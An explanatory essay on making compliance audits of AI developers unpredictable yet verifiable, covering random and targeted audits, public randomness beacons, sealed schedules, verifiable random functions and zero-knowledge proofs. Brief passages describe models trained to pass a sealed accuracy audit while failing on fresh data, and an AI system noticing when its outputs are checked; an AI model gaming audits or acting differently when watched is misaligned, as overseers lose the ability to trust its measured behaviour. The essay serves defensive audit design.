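A random audit schedule no longer surprises a developer who has read it. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests this in a simulation. A company reports a number about its system in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the reports against the true values. All the data are synthetic. The simulated companies follow fixed scripts rather than working out the best way to cheat, and the auditor learns the true value whenever it checks.

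The auditor has five possible policies:

- One audit in a fixed round.
- An audit every third round.
- Audits in four randomly chosen rounds.
- An audit every third round that also rejects any report based on too few cases.
- Two scheduled audits, followed by an audit every round if the first finds a suspicious gap.

When the company always inflated its number by five percentage points, the random schedule caught it after an average of 1.3 rounds, the audits every third round after 2.0, and the single audit after 5.0. In these tests, the company could see the schedule but didn't use it. Burnat and Davidson then gave it a script that inflated the number only in rounds without an audit. All five policies, including the random one, failed to catch it. The policy that responds to suspicion failed because the company was honest on the two known dates, which gave the auditor no reason to return.

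Next they kept the random schedule private and tested two strategies a company could use without it. A company that inflated every report was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed which rounds were safe was caught after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. It checked a third of the rounds, though, so a real auditor checking 10% would take longer.

The benchmark also shows a failure that no audit schedule can fix. A company could base its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the margin of error from about 3 points to nearly 10. The five-point lie then fell within the margin, so the auditor found nothing even when it audited the false report. The policy that required a minimum number of cases caught this at its first audit. In the rate formula, the company had reduced *d* to zero, and only a better audit could raise it.

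### Do random audits waste effort?

The main objection to random audits is that they send inspectors to places nobody suspects. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's inspections of illegally divided buildings. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed most serious, on 13% of visits they found conditions bad enough to order people out. After analysts combined the city's databases to predict the worst buildings, the figure rose to more than 70%.

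The most direct test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of factories, with the extra visits assigned at random. This group and the control group each had 480 factories, according to the paper's supplement. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group an inspection report came from.

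Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When it chose, the regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

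That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on how well the model describes the behavior of factories and officials. Weak enforcement may be another reason the extra visits achieved so little. In the year before the study, the factories averaged about 1.2 inspections and fewer than 0.08 closure orders each. Doubling an inspection rate does little if the expected penalty remains smaller than the cost of cleaning up. The experiment still gives strong reason not to expect random visits to work just because they are random.

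American workplace inspections show a larger benefit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no discernible effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

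The same three researchers later studied a national programme of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that assigned some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

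OSHA's lottery was already targeted, because it drew only from the most dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of inspecting ordinary ones. The lottery also gave the researchers a fair comparison group. If inspectors had chosen every workplace by judgment, it would have been much harder to tell what the inspections achieved and where they would achieve more.

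These American studies measure the effects of an inspector's visit, but an announced audit rate is meant to change behavior before the visit, including at companies that never get one. Workplaces in the California control group were also eligible for inspection, so if the risk of a visit had made them safer, the comparison would not show it. The studies are good evidence for targeting when the aim is to fix problems at the places inspected, but they don't show how much a known random rate deters everyone else.

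Targeting has its own problem, because an auditor learns only about the places it checks. Che and colleagues model a regulator facing a hidden risk that comes and goes, such as a new accounting loophole. If the regulator checks only when its past data suggest that a check is worthwhile today, it stops looking once things seem safe and misses the risk's return. In the long run, it does no better than a regulator that ignores its data.

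A regulator that also values information it can use later keeps checking at a reduced rate, and offenders respond by breaking the rules less often. This benefit disappears if the offenders see the same data as the regulator, because they can then work out how closely it is watching. Six AI developers that know the results of their own audits would be well placed to work this out.

### A random floor with targeted audits on top

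The usual reply to the objection is that the auditor should set an *audit floor*, a minimum random rate that applies to everyone, and spend the rest of its time on developers it has reason to suspect. A developer that thinks nobody suspects it still faces at least the minimum rate. The random audits also test the auditor's judgment, because if the auditor keeps finding violations at supposedly safe developers, it is suspecting the wrong ones.

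The floor has to meet the deterrence threshold by itself, since an unsuspected developer faces no audits beyond it. Suppose the auditor can afford 50 audits a year. If its audits catch half of violations, it needs a floor of about 16%, which uses all 50. If better audits catch 85% at the same cost, a 10% floor is enough, which takes about 31 audits and leaves 19 for suspects.

Outsiders can check the random floor more fully than the targeted visits. The floor comes from a public rule and a draw, so anyone can later compare the drawn visits with the promised rate. The draw has to come first, and targeted visits have to be additional, so that the auditor can't count an already planned visit as random. Targeted visits depend on tips, incident reports and judgment, much of which the auditor may have to keep confidential. The auditor can publish how many targeted visits it made, but outsiders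 can't tell whether it had good reasons for them.

The floor therefore protects against favoritism better than against harassment. An auditor must still visit a developer it favors at the promised rate, but it can visit a developer that has criticized it every week by claiming suspicion. A yearly cap on targeted visits to any one developer would limit this.

The auditor could also choose at random among the developers it suspects, much as OSHA did among dangerous workplaces. Before the draw, it would seal a list of these developers and the higher audit rate for each. When it later opened the list, outsiders could check that it had drawn the audits at random at those rates, but not whether each developer belonged on the list. Opening the list would also reveal to those developers that they were under suspicion, so the auditor might want to wait until its inquiries were over.

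## How can outsiders check that the draw was random?

Outsiders can check a draw if the auditor fixes everything except the random number beforehand, and the number then comes from someone the auditor doesn't control.

### A public draw, step by step

Before the year begins, the auditor of the six developers publishes:

- the list of developers, with the exact name that the calculation will use for each;
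- the audit rate, 10% per developer per week;
- the rule that turns a random number into a selection;
- the beacon and the exact time of the number it will use, such as noon every Sunday, and a fallback in case no number appears.

On Sunday, anyone can take the beacon's number, add a developer's name and the week, and hash the result. Programs usually print hashes in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 followed by A to F. Four of these digits have 65,536 possible values, from 0000 to FFFF. Under the auditor's rule, a developer gets an audit if the first four digits of its hash are below 1999, which is 6,553 in decimal. That limit selects 6,553 of the 65,536 values, so the audit rate is 9.999%, which falls short of 10% by about one audit every 350 years.

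Here is one week's draw, with invented hashes.

| Developer | First four digits | In ordinary numbers | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7C21 | 31,777 | No |
| B | D40F | 54,287 | No |
| C | 12B7 | 4,791 | Yes |
| D | 1A03 | 6,659 | No |
| E | 95EE | 38,382 | No |
| F | 4B68 | 19,304 | No |

All six calculations use the same beacon number, but the names differ, so the hashes differ too and behave like six separate draws.

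The auditor has to name the time in advance, to the minute. NIST's beacon posts 60 numbers an hour, and about 6% of them would select only one particular developer. An auditor that had promised only to use "a number from Sunday afternoon" could look through an hour of them and have a 97% chance of finding one that selected only its loudest critic. It could also manipulate the draw by trying different versions of a name, such as "Developer A" and "Developer A Inc.", after seeing the number.

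### Who produces the number?

NIST's beacon combines at least two random number generators, one of which detects photons. NIST lists choosing government officials for financial audits among its possible uses. The agency can't change old numbers unnoticed, but its staff might know a new number before it is published. NIST can mix in public facts that nobody could have known before a certain time, which proves that the number wasn't generated earlier, but the public still has to trust the staff for the period between that time and publication. A suspicious developer may be reluctant to trust them if the auditor is, like NIST, a US government agency.

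The NIST beacon is still a prototype, labeled a beta version and "work in progress" on a page last updated in February 2025. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), the agency has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025. An auditor whose promise covers several years should name a backup, although the job losses don't mean the beacon is about to close.

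The drand network spreads trust across several organizations. Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon* describes the network's operator, the League of Entropy, as a group of more than 20 independent members. According to drand's *Specification*, the members' servers first create a joint signing key, and each server holds only a share of it. For every round, each server signs the same message with its share. Once enough servers have signed (the threshold must be more than half), anyone can combine the partial signatures into a full one. The hash of the full signature is the random number. Rounds follow a fixed timetable, so the auditor can work out in advance which round will fall at noon on a given Sunday.

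With drand, the public has to trust that no group as large as the threshold is colluding. According to drand's *Security model*, anyone who collected that many key shares could calculate all future numbers. They couldn't choose the numbers, because the joint key allows only one valid signature per round, but they could sell a developer the audit schedule for years ahead.

drand has the best recent record of the three beacons. On February 28, 2026, League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime over the previous 90 days. A Swiss association now looks after the network, according to Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*, and the project page on Karma lists planned maintenance through the last quarter of 2026. The software has needed repairs, though: drand published a security post-mortem on version 2.0 in March 2025.

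CU Boulder's *Team uses quantum mechanics to make a factory for random number generators* (2025) describes the third beacon, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which the university built with NIST. CURBy creates pairs of entangled photons and sends the two photons in each pair to separate laboratories, which measure them 250,000 times a second. Their results match in a way that no prearranged list of answers could reproduce, so even CURBy's builders couldn't have programmed the numbers into it. The public still has to trust that the laboratories ran the experiment and reported its data honestly. A protocol called Twine adds a digital fingerprint to each set of data, so outsiders can trace how the raw measurements became the published number.

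Help Net Security's *CURBy* reported that the beacon was running continuously and had succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days. At that failure rate, an auditor drawing once a week would find a number missing in about one year out of eight. Unless the auditor had published a fallback beforehand, it would have to pick a replacement number itself, and nobody could be sure that it hadn't looked at the number before picking it.

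### Lottery numbers and dice

An auditor can use public lottery results instead of a beacon. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, uses them to choose ten volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, describes the method. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and specifies which future lottery draws will be used. Once the winning numbers are out, the chair hashes them to pick names from the list.

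The IETF still works this way. In July 2026, the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lottery draws, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. The chair joined the 26 winning numbers into one string, hashed it and divided the result by 168, the number of volunteers. The remainder was 20, which under the rule selected the 21st person on the list. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) prints the winning numbers and each hash, so anyone can redo the division, and gives people a week to challenge the outcome.

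Much of Eastlake's advice comes from past problems. Lottery numbers have to be sorted before hashing, because some websites list them in the order drawn and others by size. Share prices are a poor source, because a merger or a trading halt can leave people arguing over which figure to use. Three or four sources are enough, since each extra one could be late or canceled. The last source to appear should be a strong one, such as a government lottery. If most of the randomness is already public by then, someone with a little influence over the last source could work out which value would suit them.

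Election officials often prefer dice. Colorado's rules for post-election audits call for a 20-digit starting number, with each digit chosen by a public roll of a ten-sided die. A computer program then uses the number to choose which ballots to check. The auditor with six developers could more simply roll a ten-sided die for each developer every week and audit those that get a zero.

A die roll is easier for most people to understand than a hash function. But people who aren't in the room have to rely on a recording, which can't rule out that someone deleted an earlier take. Broadcasting the roll live at an announced time mostly solves this, but it requires 52 broadcasts a year. Rolling once in January and calculating the whole year's draws from that number would be less work, but everyone would know every audit date by the end of that day.

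### How to rig a public draw

An auditor that can't influence the random number can still influence the draw by changing the list. Eastlake's method divides by the length of the list, so adding or removing one name can change every selection. Suppose an auditor draws 10% of a long list of AI systems and can justify either including or excluding each of five systems. That gives it 32 possible lists. If it already knows the random number, it has about a 97% chance of finding a list that selects any particular system it wants.

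The list should be frozen before the random number exists. In 2025, the chair of the IETF's nominations committee first chose lottery draws that came too early, then, after public feedback, moved them all to dates after the deadline for disputing the list (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). Eastlake also recommends leaving doubtful names on the list and skipping them if they are drawn.

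Hashing each name separately, as in the six-developer draw, further limits the damage from errors in the list. A wrongly listed person doesn't affect anyone else's result, and someone left off by mistake can still calculate whether they would have been selected. dotFuture Manifesto's *IETF NOMCON fiasco* (2006) proposed this method for the IETF, with each volunteer's email address as the name.

That proposal followed a dispute over a repeated draw. In 2006 Lange, the nominations committee's chair, published the list of volunteers late, and it included someone whose other post made them ineligible. The draw didn't select that person, but Lange decided to draw again with new numbers to "remove any doubt", according to the announcement that Farber (2006) passed on in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. Only two of the ten people Lange first announced were among the ten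 announced after the second draw.

Some members thought a new draw was the only way to be certain of a fair result, a view that Brian (2006) defended on the mailing list. Others replied that nobody had been harmed and that the existing rules covered the case, since an ineligible person would have been skipped. dotFuture Manifesto objected that a redraw would set a precedent, and people could later demand another one whenever they disliked the result.

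The objectors had the better case. If a favorite has a 10% chance of being audited, an auditor that can find a reason to redraw when the favorite is picked can cut that chance to 1%, or to 0.1% with two redraws. It doesn't need to lie, because most procedures contain some small flaw that it could point to when convenient. IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) records a safer way to handle a volunteer dropping out. The chair promised to rerun the calculation with the same lottery numbers and take the eleventh name, which left the chair no choice about the replacement.

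Draws in which several parties supply the randomness are vulnerable instead to one party withholding its part. Suppose the auditor and the six developers each seal a secret number, then all open them, and the draw depends on all seven. Nobody can change their number after seeing the others, but the last to open already knows the result and can refuse to open. If the rest carry on without it, a developer that was about to be audited gets a second draw, and its chance of an audit falls to 1%, as with a redraw. A simple countermeasure is to audit any developer that fails to open its number.

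Beacons can face the same problem when an auditor combines them. Each of NIST's numbers includes a commitment to the randomness in the next one, which NIST says lets users combine several beacons securely. The commitment stops an operator from choosing its number in response to another beacon's, although the operator could still withhold its number. drand is designed to handle withholding by servers within its own network. Cloudflare, an internet company that has taken part in drand, explains in its documentation that the full signature is the same whichever servers contribute to it. A server that withholds its share changes nothing as long as enough others sign.

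### The visa lottery that ran twice

A draw can also fail without anyone cheating. Each year the US State Department holds a lottery for Diversity Visas, which let people from countries with few recent immigrants settle in the United States. The department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 lottery, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. It posted the results on May 1, 2011, and people soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the registration period. The department took the results offline on May 5, after about 22,000 winners had seen them, and declared the draw invalid on May 13.

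In *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*, Geisel (2011) traced the failure to a new computer program. The department had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years, but in November 2010 its managers asked a contractor to write a replacement. A coding error made the new program's ranking nonrandom, and 98% of the people it selected had applied on the first two days. The contractor had tested only whether the program selected the right total number of people and stayed within each region's limit. An auditor of AI developers would make the same mistake if it checked that its software produced about 31 audits a year but not how those audits were spread among the six companies.

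The department held a second draw from the original entries. Some of the first winners sued and lost, and The Christian Science Monitor's *After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today* reported that the new results came out the day after the ruling.

In this case the pattern was so extreme that applicants could spot it from their own submission dates. A subtler error might have gone unnoticed for years, since no outsider could repeat the draw. If the department had published a numbered list, a rule and a public random number, outsiders could have run their own programs and found that the results didn't match. The department also wouldn't have needed a second draw, because the correct program, applied to the same number, would have given the only valid result.

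If the published rule itself contains an error, everyone who repeats the calculation will get the same wrong answer. The auditor or anyone else can catch such errors by testing the rule on old beacon numbers. One week of NIST's output is enough for 10,000 trial draws. Each of the six developers should come up about 1,000 times, and a count below 900 or above 1,100 would be a strong sign that something was wrong.

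### When everyone learns the result at once

When the draw is held in public on Sunday at noon, the selected developer learns that an audit is coming, and the others learn that they won't be randomly audited until the next draw. In 53% of weeks, no developer is selected, so all six know they can relax.

The warning does no harm if the audit covers records the developer can no longer change. Each developer could send the auditor a hash of its logs for the past week by eleven o'clock, an hour before the draw. The auditor then reads the logs of the developers drawn. A developer deciding on Wednesday whether to break a rule can't know whether anyone will read Wednesday's logs, because the random number doesn't exist yet. Colorado's election audits follow this order, with counties submitting their ballot records before anyone rolls the dice. The method works only if the logs are complete when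 the developer hashes them.

A visit immediately after the draw can also work if inspectors arrive before the developer can hide the problem. Gaps in staff training, for example, would still be there an hour later. But the auditor would need inspectors waiting near all six companies for every draw, even though fewer than one company would be selected on average. The companies that weren't selected would also still be safe from inspection for a week.

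More frequent draws would shorten the safe period. If the auditor drew every hour of a 40-hour working week, with a 0.26% chance of picking a given developer each time, each developer would still have a 10% chance of at least one audit a week. But a developer that escaped one draw would be safe for only an hour. The inspectors would have to be on call all week.

An employee could restore logging or access controls in the time it takes an inspector to get through reception, so even an hour's warning is too much for checks on them. To catch these violations in progress, the auditor has to keep the result of the draw secret until its inspectors are inside, and prove afterwards that it followed the draw.

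## How can the schedule stay secret and still be proved afterwards?

The simplest way is to draw a whole year's audits in December, lock the schedule away and open it a year later.

### Sealing a year of audits

The auditor picks a long secret random number, called a *seed*, and feeds it into a published program. The program selects each of the 312 developer-weeks with a 10% chance, and the same seed always gives the same schedule. The auditor then commits to the schedule by publishing a hash of the schedule and the seed together.

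At the end of the year, the auditor releases the seed and the schedule. Anyone can recompute the hash, rerun the program and compare the schedule with the audits that took place. This proves that the auditor set the schedule before January and never changed it. An auditor that added a visit in March to punish a critic could not pass it off as random.

Outsiders have to wait up to a year to find out about a skipped audit, though. Someone also has to keep the schedule secret for that year, and a single leak in January would reveal every date.

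The auditor could instead leave the schedule in *escrow*, where a third party, such as a court or an accounting firm, keeps it. The third party can open the schedule if the auditor refuses to. It could also give the auditor only one week's names at a time, so that the auditor's staff couldn't leak the rest. But the public has to trust the third party not to leak or lose the schedule.

### Schedule shopping

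A hash doesn't show how the auditor chose its seed. The auditor could try 1,000 seeds, compare the schedules they produce and seal the seed whose schedule it likes best. *Accountable Algorithms*, from Princeton CITP, warns about this practice. A computer can try thousands or millions of seeds in minutes, while a machine that tumbles numbered balls can produce only a few draws an hour.

The table shows what an auditor could achieve. An honest schedule has about 31 audits.

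| Seeds tried | Fewest audits in any of the schedules (median) | Chance that some schedule spares a chosen developer all year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 2% |
| 100 | 19 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | Nearly 100% |

With 1,000 tries, the auditor can typically find a schedule that halves its workload. That schedule might make outsiders suspicious, because an honest draw gives 16 audits or fewer only about once in 700 years. Using the tries to spare one favored developer from audits is less likely to raise suspicion. The other five developers would still get their usual 26 or so audits between them, and at least one of the six goes a whole year without an audit in 2.5% of honest years.

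The repair, as in the airport screening example, is to mix in a public random number that doesn't exist yet when the auditor seals its seed:

1. In December, the auditor publishes a hash of its secret seed and names a beacon number due at noon on January 1.
2. When the number appears, the auditor hashes it together with the seed and feeds the result into the program.
3. At the end of the year, it reveals the seed, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

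The developers can see the beacon number, but they can't calculate the schedule without the seed.

An auditor could still cheat by sealing several seeds in different places. Once the beacon number was published, it would compute all the schedules and open only the seed that gave the schedule it liked best. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) analyzes this trick for a company that seals a private dataset and lets a later drand number decide which items it must disclose. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are bad and the company must disclose 10% of them all. With one seal, it has a 35% chance of disclosing no bad items. If it secretly makes five seals and shows only the best result, its chance rises to 88%.

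Their solution allows only one seal under each agreed name, such as "audit schedule 2027" for the auditor. The company registers its seal with several independent servers, and each server refuses a second seal under the same name. As long as one of the required servers is honest, only one seal can collect all the receipts. Outsiders also ask the servers directly what the company registered, so it can't hide a seal after an unwelcome result. If the company doesn't complete the process for that seal, it fails the audit, even if the cause was a technical fault.

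That rule is harsh, but a more lenient one would give cheats an excuse. An auditor that publishes one seal a year could follow the same principle without special servers by announcing in advance the one official journal where its seal will appear.

### A key that draws each week

Even with the beacon number mixed in, the auditor knows the whole year's audits on January 1. It would be safer if nobody, including the auditor, knew each week's audits until that week. A *verifiable random function* makes this possible with one secret key for the year.

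The function works like a hash that only the key's holder can calculate. The key has a secret half, which produces an output and a proof for any input, and a public half, which anyone can use to check the proof. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *RFC 9381*, specify several versions in enough detail for programmers to build them. The auditor of the six developers would use the function as follows:

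1. Before the year begins, it publishes the public half of its key, along with the list of developers, the audit rate and the beacon it will use.
2. Every Sunday at noon, it applies the function to the new beacon number, the week and each developer's name. As in the public draw, it audits a developer if the first four digits of the output are below 1999.
3. It makes the visits during the week. Later digits of the output can fix the day, so that the auditor can't put off a visit to suit a developer.
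4. The following Sunday, it publishes the outputs and proofs for all six developers, including those it didn't select.

A developer knows the beacon number and its own name, but without the secret half of the key it can't work out whether it will be visited. Proofs from earlier weeks don't help, because each new output still looks random to anyone without the secret half. The auditor can't fake a result, because it can prove only one output for each input.

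Suppose Developer E's output in week 20 begins with 0A3C, which is below 1999, so E is due an audit. If the auditor skips the visit, it still has to publish E's proof the following Sunday, which shows everyone that a visit was due. E knows that nobody came, and outsiders can ask the auditor for its report. If the auditor withholds the proof, anyone can see five proofs instead of six.

The proofs for unselected developers are essential. If the auditor published proofs only for the developers it had visited, a week with a skipped audit could look like one in which it had selected nobody, which happens in 53% of weeks. With proofs for all six developers, outsiders know exactly which audits should have happened. Someone who only counted audits over a year would usually fail to catch an auditor that skipped half of one developer's audits. With the proofs, they could catch it at the first skipped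 visit by checking whether the visit had happened.

The beacon number prevents the auditor from choosing a key for the schedule it produces. If the input were only the week and the developer's name, the auditor could generate 1,000 keys in December, calculate the year's schedule for each and publish the key whose schedule it preferred. For the same reason, the auditor should replace its key only on dates announced in advance. Otherwise it could replace the key whenever it disliked a result, by claiming that the key had been compromised.

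The auditor's choice of version also matters. Goldberg and colleagues warn that one version, based on RSA encryption, is safe only if its holder created the key honestly. A holder who deliberately built a faulty key might be able to prove two different outputs for the same input, and so choose whether to make a visit. The versions based on elliptic curves don't have this weakness. With an additional check on the public key, their outputs also stay unpredictable when a dishonest holder made the key, provided the input is unpredictable, which the beacon number ensures.

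### Opening the schedule without the auditor

If an auditor refuses to publish its proofs or says that it has lost the key, outsiders can't tell what it is hiding. Princeton CITP suggests that an overseer could assume the worst, much as American courts can when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Here, the overseer would treat every missing proof as a skipped audit. This works if somebody has power over the auditor. Otherwise, it's better to arrange for the results to come out without the auditor's help.

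*Time-lock encryption* locks a message so that nobody can read it until a set time. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (2023) describes a version in which the reader has to calculate a long chain of hashes in order. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, but using a faster one does. If a lock would take an ordinary computer a year to open, a developer with a chip twice as fast could open it in six months, so this is a poor way to protect an audit schedule.

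In the other method, the sender encrypts a message to a future time and relies on a group to release the matching key when that time comes. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) calls this an encrypted time vault. The drand network announced such a feature in 2022, in a post cited by *Send Message to the Future* (2024). The signature that drand publishes in each round is also the key to any message locked to that round.

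With this method, the auditor could calculate its six proofs just after noon on Sunday, lock them to drand's round for the following Sunday and publish the locked file immediately. Anyone could open it a week later, so the auditor could no longer skip a visit and then decide whether to publish the proofs. It could lock up gibberish instead of proofs, but everyone would find out within a week.

The lock depends on drand. If enough of its members colluded, they could open the file early, and if the network shut down, nobody could open it. Locking one week at a time limits the damage from a shutdown, since a file locked for a year could be opened only if drand survived the whole year. *Threshold Logical Clocks* also suggests encrypting the message to a few later, rounder times in case the group falls behind its timetable.

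A second way to stop the auditor from blocking publication is to split the secret among several holders. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of holders needed from two to three. Real systems do the same with huge numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

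The holders don't need to reassemble the secret. *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) describes a random beacon in which each holder uses its share of a key to produce a partial signature on a message. Anyone can check each partial signature against a published value. Enough valid ones combine into a single signature, which determines the random result. If the auditor's key were split this way among, for example, the auditor, a court, a university and two other bodies, the other four could send their partial signatures privately to the auditor every Sunday. The auditor would combine them and learn whom to visit. A week later, the holders would publish their partial signatures whether or not the auditor agreed.

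Requiring more holders to calculate the draw makes it harder to leak but easier to block. If any three of the five can calculate it, it takes three to leak it and three to block it by refusing to sign. If the rule requires four, it takes four to leak the draw but only two to block it. Three of five seems reasonable, provided the holders are independent of one another and of the developers.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

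The rule for the 10% floor doesn't need to be secret, but a sealed list of suspects and their higher audit rates does. The auditor would never have to open the list if it used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Princeton CITP describes a general method in which a decision-maker makes separate sealed commitments to its rule, the information it used and its decision. It then proves in zero knowledge that applying the sealed rule to the sealed information gives the sealed decision. The auditor could seal its list of rates and each week's selections, and prove that the selections follow from the list, its key and the beacon number. It could also prove that no rate on the list is below 10%.

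Courts that approve secret surveillance have a similar problem, because a suspect who learns of an investigation can sabotage it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove in zero knowledge that they acted consistently. They would also calculate overall statistics together, without showing one another their records. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules themselves are secret.

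A valid proof can still prove too little. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied systems in which a company proves that its AI model is accurate or fair without revealing the model. They found that a company that knew the test questions before sealing its model could train it to answer those questions correctly and almost everything else wrongly. Such a model could score over 99% in the audit and less than 30% on fresh data, and the proof would still be valid. Six of the nine published methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

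The researchers' remedy is for the company to seal the model before the auditor chooses the test questions. The order also matters for a secret list of audit rates. Suppose the auditor calculates Developer F's number before sealing the list and finds that F would be selected at any rate above 31%. It could give F a rate of 35% and then truthfully prove that the selection followed the list. If the auditor has to seal the list before it can calculate the number, it can still give F a high rate, but it can't be sure that F will be selected.

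Even then, someone would have to read the list and the evidence to judge whether the auditor had good reason to suspect F. With only six developers, it may be simpler to show both to a judge or an official watchdog in confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when an auditor applies a secret rule to thousands of companies or records.

### Tip-offs and stolen keys

All these designs assume that the developer doesn't find out about a visit in advance. But the inspectors have to know where they are going, and whoever books their travel might know too. The auditor's visible actions could also reveal a visit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) makes the same point about sealing the choice of which AI outputs to check. The AI system must not be able to notice the checking while it is deciding what to do.

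A verifiable random function may make tip-offs more valuable. A corrupt employee could send a developer this week's proof, and the developer could check that it was genuine before paying. Splitting the key doesn't prevent this, because the auditor still has to learn the result.

A stolen key is worse than a single tip-off because the thief could calculate every week's audits, though only once that week's beacon number appeared. In the running example, a developer with the key could break the rules in the 47 or so weeks a year when it wasn't due an audit, gain about 94 and never be caught. The auditor would publish valid proofs, carry out every audit and find nothing wrong, so the developer's record would look the same as an honest developer's.

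Princeton CITP recounts how an employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The auditor can reduce the risk of similar insider abuse by splitting the key, calculating each week's result as late as possible and telling only the inspectors who need to know.

The proofs also don't show whether an audit was superficial. Developer E's proof for week 20 would be the same whether the inspectors spent three days reading its logs or left after an hour.

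## What keeps the rate up after years of clean results?

An auditor that has published valid proofs for three years can still announce in December that it will lower the audit rate to 4% next year, and its proofs for the new year will be just as valid.

Long clean periods encourage cuts to the audit rate in three ways. The auditor may conclude that violations are rare, its staff may become less attentive because they never find anything, or whoever funds the audits may move the money elsewhere. Each needs a different remedy. Better statistics, for example, won't keep bored inspectors alert or protect the audit budget.

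### What a clean record proves

Suppose the six developers are in violation for a share *v* of weeks, and each audit catches any violation in progress. The chance that *n* randomly timed audits all come back clean is (1 − *v*)^*n*, which is 5% when *v* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean audits, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below roughly 3/*n*. This approximation is inaccurate when *n* is small, so the table gives exact figures.

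| Clean audits in a row | How long this takes at a 10% rate | Violation rate could still be | If audits catch only half of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One year, one developer | 45% | 90% |
| 31 | One year, all six | 9% | 18% |
| 62 | Two years, all six | 5% | 9% |
| 156 | Five years, all six | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 300 | Nearly ten years, all six | 1% | 2% |

After a clean year, the developers could still have broken the rules in about 29 of their combined 312 weeks. A single developer's record is even weaker evidence, because a developer that broke the rules in one week out of ten would have a 59% chance of a clean year.

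More audits would tighten these bounds, but they wouldn't show what happens at a lower rate. In the inspection game, the developer complies every week if it expects a 10% audit rate and violates every week if it expects 5%. Another developer might comply at any rate. At 10%, both produce only clean audits, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart even after 1,000 audits. If the auditor cuts its rate because the record is clean, it may remove the developer's reason for complying.

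### Attention when violations are rare

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Part of the explanation is what *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion shift, in which people change how much evidence they need before reporting a target.

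Data from an airport-scanner game show the same pattern. Players looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases on their own, so that half were cancers, they missed 12%. Baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,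 but there is no matching figure for frequent targets, so it's unclear how much rarity contributed.

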